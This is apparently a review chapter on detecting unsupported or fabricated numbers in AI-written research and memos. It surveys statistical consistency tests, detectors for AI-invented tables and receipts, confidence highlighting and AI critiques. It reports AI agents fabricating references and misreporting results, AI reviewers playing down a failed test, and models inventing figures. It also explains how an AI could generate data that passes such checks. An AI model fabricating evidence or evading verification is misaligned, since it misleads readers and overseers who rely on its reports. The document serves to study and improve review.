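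Miao and colleagues conclude that most of the analyses were sound and that the problem was selective reporting. The reviewers' approval is weaker support for this than it seems. BMJ reviewers missed about two-thirds of major planted errors, so some of these analyses could also contain serious errors that their reviewers missed. The reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Miao and colleagues planted no errors in the analyses, so they could not measure how often the reviewers approved a flawed one.

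The main point holds even if a few of the analyses were faulty. Suppose the clinic had run the imagined trial, in which reminders cut missed visits from 90 to 62, or by 31%. If late cancellations also count as missed, because the clinic can't fill those slots, the totals might be 130 and 117, a fall of only 10%. Both percentages come from real records and correct arithmetic, so neither is an unsupported number. If the memo reports only the 31%, a reviewer can trace it to the appointment book and still not learn that the other definition showed a drop only a third as large.

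To expose this, a reviewer needs to know what else the analyst tried or could have tried. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents run many plausible analyses of the same data and measuring how extreme the reported result is among them. When they applied this method to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

### Does human oversight make AI research more reliable?

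The results of one recent experiment seem much more encouraging for expert review. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of producing social science papers with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, AI agents worked from the research question to the manuscript without interruption and wrote their own analysis code. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a human researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the publication of the paper.

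Three experts evaluated 100 runs of each system. They found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. Fabricated references or evidence were the main fault in 21 unsupervised runs and 3 supervised ones. Mismatches between the results and the text, including misreported figures, were the main fault in 18 unsupervised runs and 3 supervised ones.

The comparison changes two things at once, so it does not show what the human researcher contributed. Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the two changes, with 20 runs in each condition.

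| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code handles the data | 45% | 70% |

Runs with human approval failed 15 to 25 percentage points less often, but there were too few runs to rule out chance for either difference. Fixed programs had at least as large an effect, and they do not depend on anyone noticing an error.

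The definition of failure also favors the supervised system. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when the researcher refused to approve a paper because of a serious flaw, since the flawed paper went no further. This is reasonable if the goal is to keep bad research out of circulation, but a researcher who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero. Of the supervised runs, 35% lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, yet only 16% counted as failures. Most of the difference is presumably papers that the researcher withheld. We would also need to know how many sound papers the researcher rejected to judge how well they told sound papers from flawed ones.

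The study also did not measure how the researcher examined each paper, how long it took or which errors the researcher found. In one case that Zhu and colleagues describe, the researcher seems to have had help finding the flaw. The agents tried to estimate how a Chinese health insurance program affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. The method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the program began, and a routine test in the fixed code showed that they were not. The AI reviewers at first played down the result and suggested ways around it, but the researcher refused to approve the paper.

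## Statistical tests for invented data

The researcher who stopped the health insurance paper had a failed statistical test as evidence. Similar tests exist for the numbers in a finished document. Some need only the figures on the page, while others need the raw data or comparable studies. Researchers developed most of them to catch human errors and fraud, so they may work differently on figures invented by an AI system.

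### Can 25 whole-number ratings average 3.47?

The clinic memo reports a mean satisfaction score of 3.47 from 25 patients. Anyone with a calculator can show that this mean is impossible by using the granularity-related inconsistency of means (GRIM) test, which Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced in *The GRIM test*. The test uses the mean, its number of decimal places and the number of people who answered.

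1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 3.47 × 25 = 86.75.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 87.
3. Divide by the number of people again: 87/25 = 3.48.
4. Compare the result with the reported mean. They differ, so the mean fails.

The test works because whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number. With 25 people, a total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no mean between those two is possible. Only 25 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, so a mean with decimals picked at random would fail the test 75% of the time.

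The test gets weaker as the group gets larger. With 50 people, half of random two-decimal endings fail, and with 75 people, a quarter do. From 100 people on, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't catch anything. Checking several means from the same group helps make up for this weakness in smaller groups. With 75 people, one mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing, but six have only an 18% chance of all passing.

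Percentages reported to one decimal place can be tested this way for samples of up to about 1,000 people. Brown and Heathers give an exercise in which 29.1% of 847 participants endorse a statement. That percentage is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. The memo's 18% of 12,000 appointments passes the test, as would any whole percentage of a number that large.

GRIM gives false alarms if the reviewer misunderstands how the authors calculated the mean. If six of the 25 patients skipped the question and the other 19 gave ratings totaling 66, the mean would be 3.47. The mean could also be 3.47 if each patient answered three questions and the clinic averaged all 75 answers, since 260/75 rounds to 3.47. The office manager can therefore say only that 3.47 is impossible if 25 patients each gave one whole-number rating.

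Experts have published GRIM results based on the wrong denominator. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic applied GRIM and concluded that several means were impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and with the right denominators, some of the means were possible.

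Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent psychology articles, of which 71 had suitable data. In 36 of those, at least one figure was inconsistent. They requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems, and for nine they received either the data or enough detail to check. All nine contained reporting errors, although in one case some of the suspect means were correct averages across several questions.

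The errors had ordinary causes, such as wrong sample sizes, missing answers, incorrectly copied numbers and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. The published means were unsupported, but nothing suggests that anyone fabricated them. The same may not be true of the 12 articles whose authors did not supply data.

### Recalculating a p-value

Suppose a report compares two groups of 15 people and states that "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". The t value, 2.20, is the difference between the groups divided by a measure of chance variation. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, here the number of people minus two. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The t value and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reader can check it.

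A program called statcheck searches a text for test results in a standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one (Crone, 2025, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, master's thesis, York University, Canada). For example, if a text reports t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.01, the p-value is wrong. It should be about 0.036, or 0.018 if the test counts only differences in one direction.

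Crone would class this as a minor error because both p-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The mismatch also doesn't show which number is wrong, since the author may have mistyped the t value and reported the right p-value.

Statcheck can check only statistical tests reported in the standard format. It found at least one such test in only about half of the psychology articles that Crone gave it, and it would find none in the clinic memo.

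Agreement between the numbers can also be misleading. Brown and Heathers imagine two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77, which give a t value of 2.31. If the author mistypes the first mean as 5.63, that mean fails GRIM, and recalculating t from the printed means gives 3.36. The mismatch suggests a typing error. If impossible means reproduced the reported t value exactly, Brown and Heathers would be more suspicious, because someone might have made up the means and entered them into an online calculator.

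### Benford's law and short documents

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many large collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers in many real datasets should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. A town of 10,000 people has to double before its population begins with 2, but a town of 90,000 needs to grow by only 11% before its population begins with 1 again. Quantities that grow by percentages therefore spend more time at low first digits. Auditors compare the first digits in a set of accounts with these shares because people who invent figures may spread the digits too evenly.

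Under Benford's law, a memo with ten numbers would have, on average, about three that begin with 1 and less than 0.5 that begin with 9. A set of ten numbers can't match the law closely, because a single extra 1 changes that digit's share by 10 percentage points. The clinic memo contains seven numbers, counting the total, and four of them begin with 1. That is nearly twice the expected share, but about one in eight sets of seven numbers that followed the law would have at least as many.

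Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, gives 45 numbers as a minimum for the usual test of Benford's law, and Crone cites work suggesting that adequate power requires 250. The numbers should also range over several orders of magnitude, with no cutoff and no preference for round values. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't meet these conditions, and neither can prices that mostly fall between $100 and $200. Some research also suggests that people can invent data that follow the law.

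### Results that are too similar or too strong

Other tests look for results that are possible but unlikely. Random samples vary more than people expect, so someone who invents results for several groups may make their averages or standard deviations too similar. A standard deviation measures how widely individual values spread.

The standard deviation calculated from a group of n people typically differs from the true value σ by about σ/√(2n). For groups of 15 people and a true standard deviation of 25, that is about 4.6. Hartgerink describes how the psychologist Dirk Smeesters reported standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 for three groups of this size, a range of only about one point. When another researcher simulated groups with the same true standard deviation, the calculated values were this close in only 1.21% of cases.

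A related test applies to randomized trials. Before treatment begins, the groups should differ slightly by chance, and the p-values for those differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To show what invented trials might look like, Hartgerink simulated ten, with groups of 100 and averages such as 49.913 and 49.918. Chance would usually separate the averages by about a point. The average p-value across the ten trials was 0.997.

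Hartgerink combines the p-values above 0.05 into one score:

−2 × the sum of ln((1 − p)/0.95)

A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.3 to the score, while one of 0.997 adds 11.5. Ten ordinary p-values would give a score of about 20 on average. Hartgerink's ten honest simulated trials scored 18.4, and the ten invented ones scored 118.0. The method resembles one that the anesthetist John Carlisle had used to examine published trials.

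Invented effects can also be too large, which a reviewer can check by comparing them with the results of similar studies. With raw data, the reviewer can look for relationships that a fabricator might not have known about. For example, people with slower average reaction times usually have more variable ones, and someone typing in plausible times could easily fail to reproduce that pattern.

### Researchers who fabricated data on request

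Researchers need data they know is invented to find out how well such tests work. For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) got some by asking psychology researchers to fabricate it.

In the first study, participants invented summary results for experiments on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence a person's estimate. In these experiments, people estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. The researchers compared 39 invented sets of results with 36 from laboratories that had run the experiments.

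The second study used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. It compared 28 invented datasets with 21 that laboratories had collected.

| Sign of fabrication | Performance on summary results | Performance on raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations too similar | Fairly good | Fairly good to excellent |
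| Effects too large | Fairly good | Fairly good to excellent |
| Unusual relationships between measurements | Not tested | Fairly good to excellent |
| p-values too high | Poor | Not tested |
| Unusual digits | Not tested | No better than chance |

Before they got the poor result for digits, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen had planned, in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (2016), to leave Benford's law out of their combined test because they expected it to be of little use.

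The successful methods had favorable conditions in these experiments because many laboratories had run the same tasks, so the researchers knew what genuine results looked like. A reviewer of the clinic memo would first have to find comparable studies of appointment reminders. Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues also argue against using the tests widely or automatically, because invented data may look odd in one respect and normal in another, and genuine data may violate a test's assumptions.

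### Patient records in submitted trials

Carlisle (2021) screened trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia and identified false data far more often in those with individual patient records than in those with only summary tables. Patient records can reveal problems that are not visible in averages, such as the same run of measurements appearing for several different patients.

Carlisle's judgments could not prove that anyone had committed fraud. Repeated values can come from a copying error, and no independent record showed which trials were genuine, so the screening could not measure hits and false alarms. If the journal was more likely to request records for trials that already looked suspicious, that selection would also explain some of the difference. The office manager has only summary figures, and a memo can pass a check of those much more easily than a check of the underlying records.

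### Retracted papers with fewer errors

Published fraudulent papers are a more realistic test than data invented on request. Crone collected 70 psychology articles that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, and 366 comparison articles, mostly from the same journals and years. Not every article had suitable data for every test.

| Check | Retracted articles | Comparison articles |
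|---|---|---|
| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| p-values with a minor error | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with an error that changed significance | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Articles with suspiciously high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median size of effect, in standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM barely distinguished the fraudulent articles from the comparison articles. Statcheck found fewer errors in the fraudulent articles, perhaps because their authors had taken more care or had chosen the results they wanted and calculated p-values to match. Only effect size clearly separated the groups. Of the 36 retracted articles that Crone could compare with their own comparison articles, 19 had significantly larger effects.

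The GRIM result is less certain than it looks because many articles did not report how many people contributed to each mean, and Crone had to estimate those numbers from the study's design. A wrong estimate can make a possible mean fail or an impossible one pass. The 19 out of 36 also has no matching false-alarm rate, because Crone did not test each comparison article in the same way.

Even so, the study gives reason not to treat consistency as a sign of honesty. Invented results can be made to agree from the start, whereas people who collect real data have many chances to miscopy a number.

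### AI-made receipts that don't add up

Adding up the numbers is a much simpler test, and AI-generated images sometimes fail it. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) created 935 images of shop receipts by having GPT-4o write the items and prices and an image model render them as photographs. The subtotals often didn't equal the sum of the prices, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the image model drawing digits as shapes without calculating.

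Five AI models and 30 people recruited online judged these images and 300 photographs of real receipts. The models had to check the arithmetic and decide whether each receipt was AI-generated. The people rated only how realistic the receipts looked, from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as judging the receipt fake.

| Evaluator | AI receipts flagged | Real receipts flagged | d' calculated from these rates |
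|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 97.2% | 7.0% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.9 |

On this measure, people separated fake receipts from real ones better than three of the five models did. Grok 4 flagged nearly every receipt as fake, so it caught nearly all the fakes.

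Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best models did better than people because they could check the sums. Claude flagged a wrong sum on 97.2% of the AI receipts and Gemini on 85.9%. People typically spent 14 seconds on an image and were told to judge its appearance. The study shows that a receipt can look realistic even when its prices don't add up, and that a person who judges only its appearance may never check the sum. It does not show that people would miss the errors if asked to add up the prices.

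The models' arithmetic reports are also uncertain, because nobody checked all the sums independently. Llama reported wrong sums on only 10.4% of the same receipts. Claude did not depend entirely on arithmetic. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were right, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918 when the researchers ignored fakes it had caught by arithmetic alone.

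Most office managers can add up a receipt, or use a spreadsheet to check the totals in a longer report. But these addition errors appeared in images generated by a model. An AI system that uses a calculator or writes code to produce a table can invent every price and still get the total right.

### AI-invented tables

Invented results tables have subtler patterns. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write research papers about language technology without running any experiments. They gave the model summaries of real papers on the same topic, so its tables had realistic headings and compared plausible methods, but the results were invented. They collected 976 of these papers and 1,012 recent papers by human authors.

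The invented tables were too orderly. Values rose or fell without interruption in 42% of their columns, compared with 19% in the human papers, and the invented tables also repeated values more often. The human tables were more likely to contain a number equal to the difference between two others in the same row, as happens when authors report how much one method improves on another.

Huang and colleagues built a detector that uses these patterns, the table's layout, and a comparison of how predictable the table's words and numbers are. A separate language model calculates the predictability. Invented tables tend to have conventional words but numbers that are unusual for that kind of table. The researchers set the detector to flag about 5% of human-written papers, then tested it on papers they had not used to build it.

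| Model that invented the papers | Invented papers flagged | Human papers flagged | d' calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 5.4% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 5.4% | 0.8 |

The detector worked very well on papers by GPT-4o, whose papers it was trained on, but missed nearly four in five by GPT-5.2, a newer model that has since been replaced. Although its false-alarm rate was low, false alarms could still outnumber correct detections. If 20 of 1,000 submitted papers were invented by GPT-5.2, the detector would catch about four and wrongly flag about 53 of the others.

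It is also unclear how far the detector recognizes invented numbers. One can compare detectors by how often they score a randomly chosen invented paper higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would succeed half the time. A detector trained on GPT-4o's papers succeeded 96% of the time using only features of the table's layout, such as its numbers of rows and columns. It succeeded 64% to 79% of the time using only the mismatch between words and numbers, depending on which language model calculated predictability.

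Much of the detector's success on GPT-4o's papers could therefore come from recognizing how that model formats tables. Every invented paper in the study was written by AI and every genuine one by people, so the results don't show whether the detector can tell real results from invented ones when AI wrote both papers, which is what a reader of AI analyses needs.

Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell 25 invented tables from 25 real ones, all shown without surrounding text. They scored 66% on the same measure, a little better than guessing. With only three participants, this is a rough estimate of how trained people perform.

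Huang and colleagues ran the detector on 1,469 papers from two years of a leading language-technology conference, and it flagged 17. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 5%, the detector would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. The rate evidently changed with the type of paper, so the 17 flags don't show how many papers contain invented results. Huang and colleagues describe the flagged papers as ones to examine by hand, not as evidence of misconduct.

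### Why the $100,440 passes

None of these tests would detect the clinic memo's main fault, which is that it calculates its saving from figures with no proper basis.

| Check | Result for the $100,440 calculation |
|---|---|
| Repeating the multiplication | Correct |
| GRIM | 18% of 12,000 is 2,160, a whole number |
| Statcheck | No test statistics to recalculate |
| Benford's law | Far too few numbers |
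| Similar standard deviations | No standard deviations reported |
| Large effects | Useful only with results from other reminder studies |

The first three tests detect contradictions, and four inputs that multiply to the stated total contain none. Replacing the $150 with $90 or $400 would change the recommendation, but the new total would be just as consistent with the inputs. The last test could expose an extreme invented effect, but a language model tends to produce typical values, so its 31% may well fall within the range of real studies.

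The memo fails only on the mean rating of 3.47, and an AI system could easily avoid that error. It could generate 25 random ratings from 1 to 5, save them in a spreadsheet and calculate their mean. That mean would always pass GRIM because it would be the correct mean of 25 whole numbers. If the system then generated a second group and compared the two, the p-value would pass statcheck because it would also be correctly calculated. Random numbers from a computer would also lack the excessive similarity that reveals some data invented by people.

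A consistency test can show that something is wrong with a set of figures, but passing it only means that some dataset could have produced them. To learn whether anyone collected such data, a reviewer needs information from outside the document, such as a clinic's appointment records or the result files of the AI agent that wrote the document.

### Could a lay reviewer use the tests?

None of these studies measured how many errors lay reviewers found with GRIM, statcheck or Benford's law. Brown and Heathers ran GRIM themselves, and Crone extracted the figures for it alone. The participants in the receipt study had no arithmetic task. The 260 readers in Cole's study searched for impossible figures without statistical tests and found 4.7% of them.

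The GRIM calculation takes only one multiplication and one division, and Brown and Heathers provide a spreadsheet that does both. Deciding whether the test applies is harder. The office manager would have to find out whether patients gave whole-number ratings, how many answered the question, and whether the score averages several questions. Brown and Heathers, who invented the test, misread one article on that last point, and Crone found that articles often left out the necessary sample sizes.

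An automatic checker would do the calculation for lay reviewers, but they would still have to make this judgment. If 19 patients had answered and the checker marked the 3.47 as impossible, a manager who trusted it would accuse the author of an error that didn't exist. A green tick beside the $100,440 could do more damage, because the manager might take the correct multiplication as evidence that the $150 was accurate. To find out how often either happens, researchers could give some lay reviewers a memo with the tests and others the same memo without them, then compare hits and false alarms.

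## Highlights, confidence scores and AI critiques

A green tick beside the $100,440 would draw the office manager's attention to a multiplication that is already right. Marking the 31% or the $150 would be more useful. Some interfaces try to do this by coloring the numbers with the lowest model confidence. Others attach a confidence score to an answer or add an AI-written critique. These aids let readers concentrate on a few doubtful places, but readers who trust them also accept their mistakes.

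### Red marks on uncertain numbers

The second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues provides the best evidence that highlights can help lay people catch a wrong number. The researchers asked 120 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two SUVs in each of three tasks. As in the first experiment, the right choice was the car with more cargo space for its length, and the last pair included the Toyota 4Runner, which had caused problems earlier. Everyone used an AI search tool built on GPT-3, an even older model than the one in the first experiment. One group saw plain text, another saw doubtful measurements in red, and a third saw doubtful measurements in red and the rest in green.

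The software colored numbers based on token probabilities, the probabilities that the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote. A number was red if its probability was 50% or less, so "47" would be red at 40%. At 70%, it would be green. For measurements above 1, the software considered only the part before the decimal point, so the probability of "47" determined the color of "47.2".

| What participants saw | Correct choices on the last task | Average queries on the last task |
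|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red marks | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green marks | 58% | 3.6 |

The groups did about equally well on the two easier tasks. On the last one, red marks doubled the share of correct choices. Green marks may have added nothing, since the difference between 53% and 58% is only about two people in groups of about 40.

The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both the second and third tasks by asking the tool for the whole comparison. The answer was right in the second task and wrong in the third, but only 2 of the 19 asked a follow-up question in either task. Among people who saw marks and began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up in the second task and 15 of 31 in the third, where the answer was wrong. Unlike a general warning, a red mark shows the reader which measurement to look up, and here looking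 it up took only one more query.

Even so, about half of the people in that comparison did not follow up on the wrong answer. The marks also had no clear effect on how reliable people thought the tool was. All three groups rated its reliability at about 4 out of 5 on average.

The main limitation is that the researchers made the marks informative by giving the model the correct measurements before every query except the first one in the last task. Correct figures therefore tended to have high probabilities, while the wrong cargo space usually had a low one. Anyone who asked again also got an answer based on the correct measurements. The experiment shows that many people act on good marks when a reliable check is easy, but not that token probabilities would pick out the wrong numbers in an ordinary AI answer. Asking an ordinary model again might also just repeat the mistake.

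A model can give a high token probability to a wrong figure that it has read many times, and a low one to a correct figure that can be written in several good ways, such as "31%", "about 31%" and "nearly a third". Spatharioti and colleagues point out that token probabilities do not necessarily match accuracy, and that training on human preferences can make the match worse.

In the clinic memo, the invented 31% might well be red where it first appears, because many other percentages would have fitted the sentence. If the memo repeated it in a closing summary, the second 31% would probably be green, because the model would be copying a number already on the page. The 18% could be green from the start if the model had copied it from the other clinic's report. A mark based on recalculating each number from its data would not depend on how predictable the number was.

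### Marks that readers cannot follow up

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested similar highlighting with participants who could not ask another question. The 400 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers selected both good and bad advice.

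One group saw the advice in plain form. For a second group, the software colored tokens strong red if their probability was below about 37% and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. A third group saw a reminder to verify the information. A fourth saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to infer the advice.

The table gives the results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Rejecting wrong advice corresponds to a hit, and rejecting correct advice to a false alarm.

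| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d' calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Answer not stated | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more right advice, and d' hardly changed. Only the reminder significantly improved the researchers' own measure of discernment, which is surprising because general warnings have done poorly elsewhere. That improvement could be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the reminder did not clearly improve discernment on the jar task.

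The jar task is closer to checking a number in a memo, and highlighting made little difference there. People moved more than halfway toward helpful advice 80% of the time, with or without highlighting. They resisted harmful advice 42% of the time with highlighting and 39% without. But highlighting reduced how often they adopted helpful advice almost exactly, from 47% to 30%. It seems to have made people hedge, which doesn't help a manager who has to accept or reject a figure.

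The result probably differs from the SUV experiment because of the kind of content that was highlighted. A cargo measurement marked in red is a single fact that someone can look up. An LSAT answer is usually wrong because its reasoning is flawed, and the words with low probabilities may be unrelated to the flaw. Participants also had no outside source to consult, so they couldn't resolve the doubt a red word raised. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlighting even gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

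### Confidence labels and factuality scores

A confidence label is simpler than highlighting because it rates the whole answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several kinds of label on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers that it should have divided.

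Some people saw no indicator, while others saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or wording such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 and answers labelled low confidence at 3.62. The label carried no information, but it changed ratings about as much as a fivefold error in a dose or a wrong formula did, although both effects were small.

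The differences between types of indicator were also small. They disappeared when participants learned whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since a label adds nothing at that point. The study measured impressions of a single answer, so it can't show how many errors people would catch with labels that tracked accuracy.

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". A manager who read a score on the clinic memo this way would check the memo less.

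The manager also couldn't tell from a single score for the memo which of its figures to doubt. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested scores for separate phrases and words. Across two experiments, 208 IBM employees saw a question, an answer with planted errors, and a source text that they were to treat as true. They rated a plain version of the answer and then six marked versions, which used numbers or colors from red to green to show how well each phrase or word agreed with the source.

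Coloring every phrase raised average trust in the system from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. It also made the answer seem easier to check in the first experiment (4.3 to 4.7), but the increase in the second (4.8 to 5.0) could have been due to chance. Too many marks could make answers seem harder to check. In the second experiment, where answers had more words to mark, putting a numerical score on every word lowered the ease rating from 4.8 to 3.6.

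Trust rose even though about half of the first answer was wrong. Participants may reasonably have trusted a system more when it exposed its own errors. Do and colleagues found that people who had first considered the answer accurate lost trust after seeing the marks, while the rest gained it. They suggest that the marks helped adjust trust to the right level. However, people grouped by a high or low first rating tend to give later ratings closer to the middle, even without the marks.

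Neither experiment counted the errors that participants found. The scores also came from the researchers, who knew where the errors were. A real system would have to detect the errors itself and would color some false phrases green.

### Highlights that make wrong answers look right

Highlighting can also show what an answer is based on. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models tag the important facts in a question and then tag the same facts wherever they appeared in the step-by-step answer. The software showed each fact in the same color in both places, so a reader could follow it from the question into the reasoning.

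The researchers showed 63 university students answers to arithmetic and reading questions, written by 2024 models including GPT-4o. Half of the answers in the pool were right. Each student judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had at most two minutes for each.

| Measure | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
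| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| d' calculated from these rates | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Highlighting cut checking time by about a quarter and helped students recognize right answers, but it reduced the share of wrong answers they caught from nearly three-quarters to just over half. Most of the change came from students being more willing to accept any answer, though their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') also fell slightly.

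Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlighting would still improve overall accuracy in practice because models are usually right. Their argument holds at these rates. If 5 of 100 answers were wrong, students would judge about 83 correctly with highlighting and 78 without it, though someone who accepted every answer would judge 95 correctly. But students would catch 2.7 of the 5 wrong answers with highlighting and 3.6 without it, so highlighting would hurt a reviewer whose job is to find errors.

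A likely reason is that the highlighted facts do appear in the question. A student who compares the colors finds that they match, but the mistake is in how the answer uses the facts. Similarly, highlighting the 12,000 in the clinic memo would accurately show that it came from the clinic's records, but could make the $100,440 look better supported than it is, because the total depends just as much on the 31%.

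### Written critiques

A critique explains what is wrong as well as where. For the clinic memo, an AI critic might write: "The memo gives no source for the $150 per missed visit. At $75, the saving would be $50,220." The manager would then know what to ask the finance office and how much the answer could change the estimated saving.

Early research on AI critiques used models that are now old. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize computer code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These people could read code, so they were not lay reviewers.

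*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) applied critiques to AI summaries of research. A model compared each sentence of a summary with the abstracts it cited and explained whether they supported the sentence. According to one summary, family doctors who controlled their own budgets had secured shorter waiting times for patients. GPT-4 objected that the abstract mentioned only that the study had investigated this, and gave no result.

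George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all of its "supported" verdicts but only 66% of its "unsupported" ones, so a reader who accepted every objection would have rejected many sound claims. But the researchers thought they would have missed many of the real errors without the critiques, and expected nonexperts to miss them too. The nonexpert contractors they hired to evaluate academic claims agreed with each other on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

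In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to help them judge whether sentences were factually correct. When the assistant was right, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so seeing the evidence and reasoning evidently did not protect them from its mistakes.

A shared critique may also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the scores, pulling them toward a common starting point, but a trial with four people and one paper is too small to establish this. If critiques do have this effect,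 four managers who read the same one would provide fewer than four independent checks.

Even experts sometimes have to take a critique on trust. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One of them commented on three points by the model Gemini 3.0, each time admitting that they lacked expertise in the analysis procedure but adding that "this critique seems reasonable". A lay reviewer would lack the expertise to judge almost every technical objection.

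No known study from 2025 or 2026 has given lay reviewers an AI critique of a complete analysis and counted how many unsupported numbers they found with and without it. The available results suggest that correct critiques would help reviewers and incorrect ones would harm their performance, so the benefit would depend largely on how many errors AI reviewers find on their own.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

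A contradiction between two numbers in the same document should be among the easiest errors to find, because both numbers are on the page. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. In one type of error, the abstract or introduction gave a different value from the results, such as a 2.5-fold speedup instead of 2.25. Other errors reversed a trend or gave a p-value of 0.08 for a result that the paper called significant.

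Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. Both are well behind the best current models. They found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check numbers and claims against the results.

| Type of error (ordinary request, text only) | Found by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Found by Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Two values that contradict each other | 1% | 36% |
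| Invalid statistical claim | 28% | 67% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage because Alharbi had also used it to propose the errors and to judge whether the reviews had found them. A researcher who rechecked 63 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them. The models also invented material in half of the reviews based on text alone, describing figures they had not received.

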